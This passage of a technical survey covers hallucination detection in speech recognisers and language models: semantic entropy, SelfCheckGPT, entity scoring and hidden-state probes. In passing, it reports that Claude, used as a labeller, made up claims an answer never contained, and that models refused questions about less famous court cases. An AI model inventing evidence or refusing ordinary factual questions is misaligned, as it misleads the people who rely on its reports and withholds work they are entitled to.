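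At that setting, the Voxtral detector flagged only about 1% of transcripts without inventions. If 1% of transcripts contained inventions, its precision would be about 38%, far better than the 7% calculated above. But the labels, which came from an automatic rule combining word error rate with a score for changed meaning, were much easier to match. When the researchers checked such a rule against 1,950 transcripts labelled by people, nearly everything it marked was an invention, but it found only 44% of the inventions. The test therefore mostly measures how well the detector finds severe cases.

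The detectors' performance also depended heavily on the type of recording. The researchers trained them on parliamentary speech and then tested them on telephone conversations. The Qwen detectors flagged 67% to 79% of the transcripts, although the automatic rule marked only 21% as inventions. Between 71% and 75% of their flags were wrong, and plain entropy had a better F1 (0.58 against at most 0.45). The detectors' scores still ranked the transcripts reasonably well, so the main problem was that the threshold no longer suited the audio. Someone with labelled telephone calls could reset it. On speech translation, detectors trained on transcription did little better than guessing, and a new threshold would not have helped.

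*NPUsper* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that transcribes live speech on phones and uses attention to flag individual words while Whisper is still generating the transcript. Whisper is built to process 30 seconds of audio, so programs usually pad shorter recordings, which wastes computation. Without the padding, the small "base" version of Whisper invented text in 34.4% of 250 audiobook clips.

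For each word, the detector finds the moment in the recording that gained the most attention since the previous word and the moment that lost the most. If the gain is earlier than the loss, attention has jumped backwards, so the system discards the word and stops writing. No inventions remained in the 250 clips, and about 10% of the detections were mistakes. The detector has to ignore punctuation and word fragments, whose attention is often scattered. When they were included, two-thirds of the detections were wrong. On Whisper medium, the same settings reduced inventions from 36.4% to 6.8%.

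These are impressive results for a rule that needs no training, but Lee and colleagues caused the inventions by removing the padding. Text invented this way typically repeats words or runs on after the speech has ended, when attention has nothing left to follow and is likely to jump back. If a model invents a phrase over a noisy patch in the middle of a call, its attention could keep moving forward through the audio, and the phrase could pass the check.

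### Where the audio stops guiding the text

Some of the evidence is present before the decoder writes anything. Aparin and colleagues trained linear probes on Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the sound, to predict which clips of noise would get past the built-in filter. For large-v3, the AUC averaged 0.77 across layers and was highest in the deepest ones. Performance depended heavily on the training data, and a probe trained on only one collection of noises had an AUC of 0.62 on the full test set. These results show that the encoder contains information about which noises Whisper will mistake for speech, but not whether it contains similar information about words invented within real speech.

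Sayed and colleagues looked for the point where a recogniser's output comes to depend on the encoder. They skipped one encoder layer at a time in a CTC recogniser and a transducer, the two designs that tie text to frames of audio. Skipping a middle layer made little difference, but skipping the last one ruined nearly every transcript from the CTC model and most of those from the transducer. A language model judged 354 outputs from these and related experiments and found no fluent inventions. Instead, the CTC model produced garbled letters and the transducer repeated itself. Sayed and colleagues conclude that losing contact with the audio is necessary for a fluent invention but not enough to cause one.

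Glazer and colleagues passed the output of Whisper's earlier encoder layers straight to its decoder, so the decoder received half-processed sound. With layers 20 to 27, Whisper sometimes wrote a grammatical sentence that began like the recording but then departed from it. For example, it transcribed a reading that starts "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." When Sayed and colleagues did the same with their recognisers, they got garbled text or almost none. Whisper's decoder seems to have learned enough about language to finish a sentence without the audio, which fits the earlier argument that recognisers tied to frames are less prone to inventing text.

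Repetition loops have a more specific cause. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings that made Whisper repeat itself and altered one part of the decoder at a time. Changing the attention to the audio in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Changing just one of the decoder's 640 attention heads, in layer 18, could stop 78%. They found no component that had a comparable effect on invented sentences.

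Repetition loops are also the easiest inventions to flag, because repeated text compresses well, but they become less common in better models. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in a set of recordings and counted the inserted words. Whisper small added 51,797, of which 86% were in repetition loops. Large-v3 added 10,365, of which only 35% were in loops. A check for repetition would miss about 6,700 of the larger model's inserted words, nearly as many as the 7,300 it would miss from the small model.

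## Token probabilities and repeated sampling in text generation, from 2020

Translation programs and chatbots compute the same kind of token probabilities as end-to-end speech recognisers, so researchers could try the same scores on the text these systems generate. In 2020, Marina Fomicheva and colleagues used such scores to estimate the quality of machine translations. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) then tested whether the scores could find the rare translations with little or no connection to the source.

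### Translations that ignore the source

The researchers trained a German-to-English system on news-translation data and had it translate about 1.3 million sentences outside its training data. One German sentence was a complaint that bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm. The system translated it as a description of a hotel "in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station".

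Researchers ran several detectors and took the about 5,000 translations that each one rated worst. Professional translators then labelled 3,415 of these. About 60% were correct, 31% had ordinary errors and 9% (294 translations) were fabrications.

The best detector that works without a correct translation was the average log-probability, which Whisper also uses:

score = (1/L) × Σ log p(token | source, earlier tokens)

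Here L is the number of tokens. This score did about as well as COMET, a measure that compares the output with a correct translation. A version of COMET that needs no correct translation found less than half as many fabrications. Nearly all the translations in which most of the attention went to the end-of-sentence marker were correct, although earlier researchers had distrusted translations with this pattern.

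The translators saw only text that at least one detector had marked as suspicious, so the study can't show how many fabrications every detector missed. A low log-probability also didn't prove fabrication, since a third of 200 translations flagged this way were correct.

The researchers had the system retry each flagged sentence. It produced ten alternatives with dropout, and they chose the best using the version of COMET that needs no correct translation for comparison. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the rate of fabrications fell by two-thirds. Picking the alternative with the highest log-probability worked less well. Whisper's retries use a similar rule.

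### Doubt about facts and doubt about wording

A low probability is harder to interpret in a chatbot's answer than in a translation. The source text limits what a good translation system can write, whereas a chatbot can phrase a correct answer in many ways.

A low token probability sometimes indicates uncertainty about a fact. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) compare the openings "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". After the first, a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. The second doesn't identify a particular John Smith, so the model spreads the probability over many professions, and the one it writes may well be wrong.

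A model can spread its probability over different ways of saying the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now gives 90% of the probability to Paris. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

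### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn and colleagues built a method on this addition and called it semantic entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it on more models and kinds of question.

The method starts by sampling ten answers to the same question from the model at a temperature of 1, with only the random choices differing between runs. The model also gives one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which the researchers treat as its best attempt and mark as right or wrong.

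The next step groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, a test known as mutual entailment. The question counts as part of each answer, because "Paris" alone implies nothing about France. A program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They checked its decisions by hand on 300 answers and found that it was right for 92.7% on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

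The last step computes the entropy over the groups, where P(c) is the probability of group c:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

The standard version calculates P(c) by adding up the length-adjusted probabilities of the answers in the group, then rescaling the totals to sum to 1. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs no token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

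Suppose someone asks where a little-known composer was born. Five of the ten answers mean Lyon, three mean Geneva and two mean Turin. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

For ten samples, the highest possible semantic entropy is 2.30, when every answer has a different meaning. If all ten answers mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0, however much their wording varies. It is still 0 if the composer was actually born in Turin, so the method can't flag errors that a model makes consistently.

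Each question also gets one score, whichever answer the user receives. In the split example, a user who received the correct answer, Turin, would see the same warning as one who received Lyon.

### How well semantic entropy finds wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and simple mathematics. They left out the background passages that come with some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes when given them. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer and labelled it right or wrong.

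Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. Two other methods scored about the same as ordinary entropy. One showed the model its sampled answers and asked whether its best answer was true (0.698). The other was a probe on the final hidden state (0.687), which did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

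The method is designed to detect "confabulations", the researchers' term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, LLaMA 2 gave a different answer each time it was asked what a protein called STARD10 does. Some of the method's failures come from consistent errors, which it isn't designed to find but the labels still count as wrong.

Grouping causes other failures. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the same model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

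Generating the ten extra answers takes the most computation. Comparing every pair of ten answers would take 45 comparisons, but answers that fall into a few groups need far fewer. Kuhn and colleagues say that each comparison takes much less time than generating a single token with the main model.

### SelfCheckGPT

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, and two samples will rarely cover the same ones in the same order. Manakul and colleagues dealt with this by checking one sentence at a time. Their method, SelfCheckGPT, needs only the generated text. It generates a passage, samples 20 more from the same prompt, and measures how well they support each sentence of the first.

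They compared several ways of measuring support. The most accurate asks a language model whether a sentence is supported by a sampled passage, and scores 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else. The sentence's score is the average:

score = (1/20) × Σ (result for each sampled passage)

If six of the 20 passages support a sentence and 14 don't, the sentence scores 0.7. A version that needs less computation replaces the question with a small entailment model that estimates how likely each passage is to contradict the sentence. The version that needs the least computation counts words and scores a sentence by whichever of its words appears least often in the samples.

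For the test, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. Annotators labelled 40% of the 1,908 sentences as wholly invented, 33% as partly wrong and 27% as accurate. The table gives the average precision for finding any false sentence, and for the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented.

| Method | Any false sentence | Wholly invented sentence |
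|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.730 | 0.297 |
| GPT-3's average log-probability | 0.832 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3's least likely token | 0.875 | 0.359 |
| LLaMA's average log-probability | 0.754 | 0.303 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 0.856 | 0.410 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 0.925 | 0.452 |
| SelfCheckGPT, yes/no question | 0.934 | 0.532 |

The first column makes every method look better than it is, because nearly three-quarters of the sentences were false. In the second column, the yes/no version is clearly better than GPT-3's own probabilities, but its average precision of 0.53 still means many false alarms. Precision rose to 0.65 when the researchers gave the checker the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples, so some of the errors come from using the model's own text as evidence.

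In the LLaMA row, the token probabilities for GPT-3's passages come from LLaMA instead of GPT-3, and they perform barely better than guessing. Manakul and colleagues attribute this to differences in style, since one model may assign low probability to another's ordinary phrasing. LLaMA's entropy does better, at 0.808 and 0.390.

Checking each of 1,908 sentences against 20 sampled passages takes 38,160 yes/no questions. The researchers estimated that this would cost $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT, or about 84 and 8 cents per passage, not counting the cost of generating the samples. With ChatGPT as the checker, using four samples instead of 20 cut the cost to a fifth and lowered the rank correlation with human ratings of whole passages from 0.78 to 0.76. Prices have fallen a great deal since 2023, but the number of questions still grows with the length of the text.

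A sentence can also mix true and false details, and a single score doesn't show which ones are false. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore applies the same kind of check to individual facts.

### Semantic entropy for paragraphs

Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long text. A language model splits a paragraph into separate claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, and the original model answers each question three times. The method computes the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averages it over the six questions.

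If the original claim is that the composer was born in Lyon and the new answers are Lyon, Lyon and Geneva, the entropy is 0.56 nats. It is also 0.56 if all three new answers are Geneva, because the four answers still split three to one and the formula does not account for which one is the original. The second case is stronger evidence against the claim. SelfCheckGPT would distinguish the two because it counts disagreements with the original text.

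The researchers tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims in the biographies, 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUC than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true, with or without showing it the new answers first. Most errors came from questions that did not address the claim's main point.

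The procedure takes a lot of computation. The biographies in this test averaged about 440 characters and seven claims. Each claim needs 18 new answers, so checking one short paragraph takes nearly 130, plus the calls that write the questions. Each answer is only a few words long, which limits the computation, but the reader has to wait for the whole process to finish before seeing the flags.

### Scoring names and dates one by one

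Token probabilities have the advantage of pointing to exact words. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this on HalluEntity, a dataset of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 short units, such as a name, a date or a verb. The units average 1.63 words, and 15% are fabricated.

The labels come from an existing collection of the same biographies, in which every factual claim is marked true or false. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is right, but the place is wrong and counts as fabricated. GPT-4o used these labels to label individual words, and the researchers checked and corrected the results. Small words such as "he" and "on" count as not fabricated.

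They compared five scores. Two are the negative log-probability and the entropy of each token, averaged over the unit. The other three try to take meaning or context into account:

- *Claim-conditioned probability* looks at the ten most likely tokens at each position and compares the ones that would keep the meaning with the ones that would contradict it. If "physician" has a probability of 0.4, "doctor" 0.3 and "lawyer" 0.1, the plain score for "physician" is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The adjusted score is −ln (0.7/0.8), or 0.13.
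- *SAR* multiplies a token's negative log-probability by how much the meaning of the sentence changes without that token.
- *Focus* scores only keywords such as names and nouns, and allows for how common each word is. It also adds part of the scores of earlier tokens, weighted by attention, because a detail that depends on a doubtful one is doubtful too.

The table gives the results with Llama3-8B. The last two columns show what these results imply for a typical biography of 120 units, 18 fabricated and 102 sound, at the threshold that best balances precision and recall.

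| Score | AUC | Average precision | Fabricated units caught (of 18) | Sound units flagged (of 102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.57 | 0.17 | 13 | 61 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 15 | 76 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.25 | 18 | 102 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 9 | 26 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 12 | 19 |

The first two scores flag most of the biography, and their average precision is close to the 0.15 expected from guessing. Claim-conditioned probability directly addresses the problem of synonyms, but it does best by this measure when it flags everything. Focus is much better, but three in five of its flags are wrong.

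The plain log-probability tends to raise false alarms at the start of a sentence, where the model has many ways to begin. Fabrication is more common later, affecting 36% of the last six words in a sentence compared with 9% of the first six. The log-probability misses more fabrications there, where each word follows more predictably from the ones before. Focus misses fewer by carrying uncertainty forward from earlier tokens, but it raises more false alarms towards the end of the sentence.

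Names are a common source of error. Focus flagged "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale" in an actress's biography, although both were correct. Part of Focus's advantage comes from ignoring words such as "is" and "to", which are rarely fabricated. Among named entities alone, it catches most fabrications but also flags many correct names. SAR instead misses fabricated places, because it gives little weight to words whose removal barely changes the meaning of a sentence, such as "Santa" in "Santa Cruz".

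Yeh and colleagues repeated the test with 17 models from several families. Focus always ranked first, and a larger model usually improved the AUC by less than 0.01. When fewer than 10% of a biography's units were fabricated, every score had an F1 of only about 0.2.

These results may understate what a model's own probabilities can do, because ChatGPT wrote the biographies but other models scored them, as LLaMA did with poor results in the SelfCheckGPT tests. Focus still compares well with newer detectors that don't use token probabilities. On the same dataset, *Enoki* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.78 for GPT-5.2 when prompted to mark the errors, the same as Focus with Llama3-8B. Enoki's best system, which extracts facts from the text and verifies them, reached 0.80. Its lead was larger in average precision, where it scored 0.55, compared with 0.40 for Focus and 0.37 for GPT-5.2.

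Yeh and colleagues left out semantic entropy because it doesn't give a score for each token. Obeso and colleagues later used token probabilities and semantic entropy as baselines for their probes.

### Which models still return token probabilities

The methods differ in what they need from the model and how much work they add.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Probability of each chosen token | Almost none |
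| Entropy | Probabilities of the alternatives too | Almost none |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Probabilities of ten alternatives | Entailment checks at each token |
| Focus | All probabilities and the attention weights | Finding keywords |
| Semantic entropy, standard | Probabilities of the sampled answers | Ten more answers, grouped by meaning |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | Text only | Ten more answers, grouped by meaning |
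| SelfCheckGPT | Text only | Up to 20 more passages, plus checks on each sentence |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all of these. Customers of commercial models have fewer options, and their access has narrowed as companies have moved to models that reason before answering.

OpenAI's models return log-probabilities in some settings. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and got the log-probability of each chosen token. Requests for two or more alternative tokens, which are needed to calculate entropy, often failed, although one user later got 20 from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. OpenAI's guide says that developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If log-probabilities also require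 reasoning to be off in the GPT-6 models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot return them.

Google has stopped providing token log probabilities (logprobs) for its Gemini 3 models. Dong (2025) announced the feature for Gemini on Google's cloud service in July 2025, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Users in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests had suddenly begun to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that it was intentional and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get logprobs from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in the first thread said that they had stopped for 2.5 as well.

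Anthropic offers an interface for software written for OpenAI's models, and its documentation says that the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities.

Discrete semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT need only repeated answers, so they still work with these models. But a reasoning model may write a long chain of reasoning before each answer, so generating 10 or 20 samples would take much more computation. A developer could instead run the finished text through an open model, as Yeh and colleagues did, but the score would measure how improbable the text is under a different model.

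## Probes that flag fabricated names, dates and citations as they are written

A probe on a model's hidden states can score each token as the model writes it, so software can mark a doubtful name before the sentence ends.

### Earlier probes for true and false statements

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to predict whether simple statements about cities, animals and other topics were true, using a language model's hidden state at the end of each statement. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), such classifiers predicted truth better than the probability the model gave the statement. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B and got an AUC of at least 0.96. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested Azaria and Mitchell's method on twelve model architectures and reports an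 average AUC of 0.88 on a benchmark called HaluBench. Five other detectors that use internal states did little better than guessing.

Other researchers soon found limits to these probes. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that the signal probes use is concentrated in a few informative tokens, and that probes carry over mainly to tasks that need similar skills. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe did no better than ordinary entropy.

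Most of this work used short statements or answers with one label each. Han and colleagues studied long answers in *Simple Factuality Probes* (2025), using models of up to 405 billion parameters. Their method doesn't require sampling many answers, but as Gupta and Buscaldi point out, it gives one score to a whole claim. It therefore can't mark a single wrong date within a claim.

### Labels from a model with web search

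Obeso and colleagues wanted a score for every token, which requires labels on exact words. They labeled entities, such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations, because these have a clear beginning and end.

The researchers took 2,280 fact-seeking prompts from an existing collection, LongFact, and wrote roughly ten times as many of their own. The new prompts, LongFact++, ask about specialised topics, people's lives, research literature and US court cases. They used landmark cases because the models refused to answer questions about less famous ones, which left nothing to label. The researchers also asked for as many specific details as possible, which encourages fabrication.

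Claude 4 Sonnet then extracted the entities from each answer and searched the web for evidence. It labelled each entity as supported, not supported, or impossible to settle with the information available. The researchers counted the last two labels as fabricated, so a true detail that the search couldn't confirm was treated the same as an invented one. They also instructed Claude to reject real entities that were wrong in context, such as the wrong year for a person's birth.

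Claude also made up some of the claims it objected to, such as a sum invested in Facebook that the answer never mentioned. The researchers therefore discarded every label whose text didn't match the answer exactly.

### How the probe scores a token

The basic probe is a linear classifier:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the hidden state at one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, then adds the results and b together. The function σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12.

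The hidden state comes from a layer 95% of the way through the network, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Training changes only w and b, so the probe doesn't affect what the model writes. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

### Why the probe trains on the highest score

The obvious way to train the probe is to assign 1 to every token in a fabricated entity and 0 to every other token. This labels some correct tokens as fabricated, because the error often covers only part of the entity. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong.

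Suppose the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" are all labelled 1 and have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The usual loss for a token labelled 1 is −ln p, where p is its score, so the losses are 2.3, 2.3, 1.6 and 0.1. Nearly all the loss comes from the first three tokens. Training would therefore raise the scores of "born" and "in", which appear just as often before correct dates.

The span-maximum loss uses only the highest score in the span. For the fabricated date, that score is 0.9, so the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, and this example changes the probe little in training. If the date were correct, the loss would be −ln (1 − 0.9), or about 2.3, and training would push the highest score down. The loss therefore trains the probe to give at least one high score in a fabricated span and only low scores in a correct one.

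Obeso and colleagues combine the two losses:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ over tokens [weight × BCE(label, p)] + ω × Σ over spans [BCE(label, highest p)]

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the same loss used to train the confidence modules for speech recognisers. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The token loss gives the probe plenty to learn from at first, and the span loss later focuses it more on the most informative token.

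Tokens inside labelled entities have a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 1, because the others are far more numerous. The low weight also reduces the penalty when the probe flags a fabrication that Claude missed. Once ω reaches 1, tokens outside the labelled entities no longer affect the loss.

### A stronger probe that changes the model

The stronger version also trains LoRA (low-rank adaptation) weights, which are small matrices added to every layer before the probe. These weights adjust the model's hidden states to make fabrications easier to detect. But the model also generates its text from those hidden states, so the adjustment can change what it writes.

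Obeso and colleagues measured this side effect on Llama-3.1-8B. They used GPT-4.1 to compare the altered model's answers with the original's, and they ran MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In one version, they added a penalty for changing the model's token probabilities.

| Version | AUC on LongFact | Answers preferred to the original's | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 50% (unchanged) | 70.9% |
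| LoRA probe, default settings | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| LoRA probe, with penalty | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The default LoRA probe finds more fabrications but makes the model's answers noticeably worse. Adding the penalty removes nearly all the damage and lowers AUC by only 0.004. The main published results use the default settings, so they slightly overstate how well a developer could detect fabrications without harming the model.

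### Long answers and trivia

For the main tests, the researchers trained probes on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Recall is the share of labelled fabrications found at a false positive rate of 10%. HealthBench is a set of medical questions that the researchers kept out of the training data.

| Method | LongFact, AUC | LongFact, recall | HealthBench, recall | Trivia, AUC | Trivia, recall |
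|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 24% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 26% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 71% | 0.98 | 95% |

On long answers, the LoRA probe finds more than twice as many fabrications as entropy does at the same false-alarm rate. The method also works with fewer labels, with LoRA probes reaching AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact for three other models that had only 2,000 labelled answers each.

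Entropy does much better on trivia. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it had a higher AUC than the linear probe (0.94 against 0.92). A trivia question fixes what the answer must be about, so a wide spread of probability usually means doubt about the fact, whereas a long answer could continue in many ways at any point. To compute semantic entropy for long answers, Obeso and colleagues had the model write ten continuations from the words just before each entity. After "In 1954 she moved to", the continuations might correctly name a city, a country and a university, and the method would count these differences as uncertainty.

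All the trivia scores are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five. This excluded questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

Trivia is much easier to label than long text, but it is a poor substitute for long text as training data. Probes trained only on trivia had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. When tested on trivia, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of the AUC of probes trained on trivia.

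Obeso and colleagues also prompted the model to judge whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models for this task helped little. The hidden states therefore contain information that the models' answers don't reliably reflect.

The LoRA probe's precision depends on how often the model fabricates. At the settings in the table, if 12 of the 60 names, dates and other details in an answer were fabricated, nearly two-thirds of the probe's flags would be correct. If only 3 were fabricated, about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

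### Errors in the labels

To test the labels, the researchers took passages from Wikipedia, had a language model reword them, and planted 904 errors. Claude found 729 of these, or 80.6%. It also labelled as fabricated 15.8% of the entities it checked in the unaltered text. A person separately checked 50 labels on real answers and agreed with 84%.

Claude missed 175 planted errors because it never picked them out as entities. It correctly labelled every planted error it did pick out. The evaluation scores the probe only on entities that Claude picked out, so the probe's 72% recall is a share of the fabrications Claude found, and the test doesn't measure its recall on the rest. The evaluation also ignores any flags on the words between entities, though a reader would see those flags.

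The false alarms in the labels could matter even more. If 200 of 1,000 details were fabricated, the error rates from the Wikipedia test would give 161 correct "fabricated" labels and 126 wrong ones. A perfect detector would flag none of those 126 details, so it would appear to miss 44% of the fabrications. Since the probe found 72%, fabrications may make up more than 20% of the details in the test answers, or the labels may be more accurate than in the Wikipedia test. The probe may also have partly learned what Claude tends to doubt, because Claude was instructed to be sceptical of obscure claims and a model's hidden states may well reflect how obscure a subject is.

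When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the AUC rose by only about 0.01. This suggests that the choice of labeller matters little, although two models from one company, following the same instructions, may make the same mistakes.

A sentence can be false even when every name in it is real, such as a claim that one scientist taught another when the two never met. The method isn't designed to find such false relations, because no single entity is wrong. Claude caught some by labelling a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", but the researchers still list relations as a limitation.

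### Stopping an answer when the score is high

Obeso and colleagues tried using the scores to stop wrong answers before anyone saw them. They gave the models SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above a threshold. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B at a threshold of 0.5, calculated per 1,000 questions from the published percentages.

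| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, correct answers fell from 44 to 13. The researchers conclude that losing so many correct answers makes the approach impractical.

Flagging doubtful answers instead of deleting them would keep the correct ones among them. But half of the answers that the probe let through were wrong, so readers couldn't assume an unflagged answer was correct.

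### A test on a newer model while it writes

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied the approach to Google's Gemma-3-12B. They used the LongFact++ prompts and got labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. One probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and a second uses the hidden states across the claim to predict whether it is fabricated.

The second probe had an AUC of 0.94 when the researchers gave it claims Gemini had already marked. In live use, it had to rely on the first probe to find the claims, and further training had changed the model since the researchers built the probes. At a fixed threshold, 85% to 88% of the flags were correct, and the flags covered 56% to 61% of the fabrications.

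These figures are closer to what a reader would experience than an AUC on marked entities. The probe's warnings are fairly trustworthy, but it misses about two in five fabrications. Precision would probably be lower on everyday questions, because the test prompts ask for long, detailed answers with about 64 checkable claims each.

Prasad and colleagues made the model reconsider each flagged claim and either keep, withdraw or correct it. The model successfully corrected 22% of the fabrications that the probes caught and withdrew another 36%. With the best settings, the whole system reduced fabrications by 58%. More than half of this reduction came from leaving the corrections in the text, after which the model made fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final assessment, so any systematic mistakes would affect both.

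*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared probe designs under controlled conditions and found that simple linear probes on hidden states and attention were hard to beat, even with few labels.

### Detecting another model's fabrications

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether a probe could find fabrications in text from a different model. They passed the finished text through the probe's model, which produced hidden states as if it had written the text. Across five models, the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text.

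It is surprising that a probe on one model can flag fabrications in another model's text if the probe measures the writing model's uncertainty, because the model reading the text didn't choose any of the words. One explanation is that language models are trained on much the same material, so a name that one model invented is also unfamiliar to another. Another is that the probe responds to features of the text, such as the kinds of detail that models often get wrong. For example, a page number in a citation might raise the score whoever wrote it.

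The effect of model size suggests that probes rely partly on what the underlying model has learned. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues think that larger models state true facts that smaller models haven't learned, so probes on the smaller models flag them. A probe that had learned only which kinds of detail are risky would probably gain less from a larger model. But the larger models also had more LoRA weights to train. Training these weights adapts a model to judging text, so the extra weights may explain some of the larger models' advantage.

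The result means that an open model could check text from a commercial model whose hidden states are unavailable. Token probabilities transferred much less well between models, as LLaMA's poor results on GPT-3's passages showed. Gupta and Buscaldi extend the idea by using outside models to look for the start of each fabrication.

A probe's weights don't transfer between models. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of probe on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3, all with about 8 billion parameters and hidden states of the same length. When the probes received hidden states from a different model, their AUC dropped close to 0.5. Each model arranges its information differently, so each needs its own probe.

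Detection can also get worse on a new subject or task. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers that use very few of a model's neurons. Their average AUC was 0.78 on the subject area they were trained on and 0.56 on others. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes moved from one collection of texts to another scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though the training data included summaries. The steady results on HealthBench are more encouraging, but Obeso and colleagues used the same labelling method there as in training.

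### Doubt, or an unfamiliar subject

Much of what a probe detects seems to be whether the model knows the subject, which is related to its confidence in a particular statement but not the same. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated two kinds of wrong answer. A model that says the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is guessing, while one that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using his real association with the city, but is still wrong.

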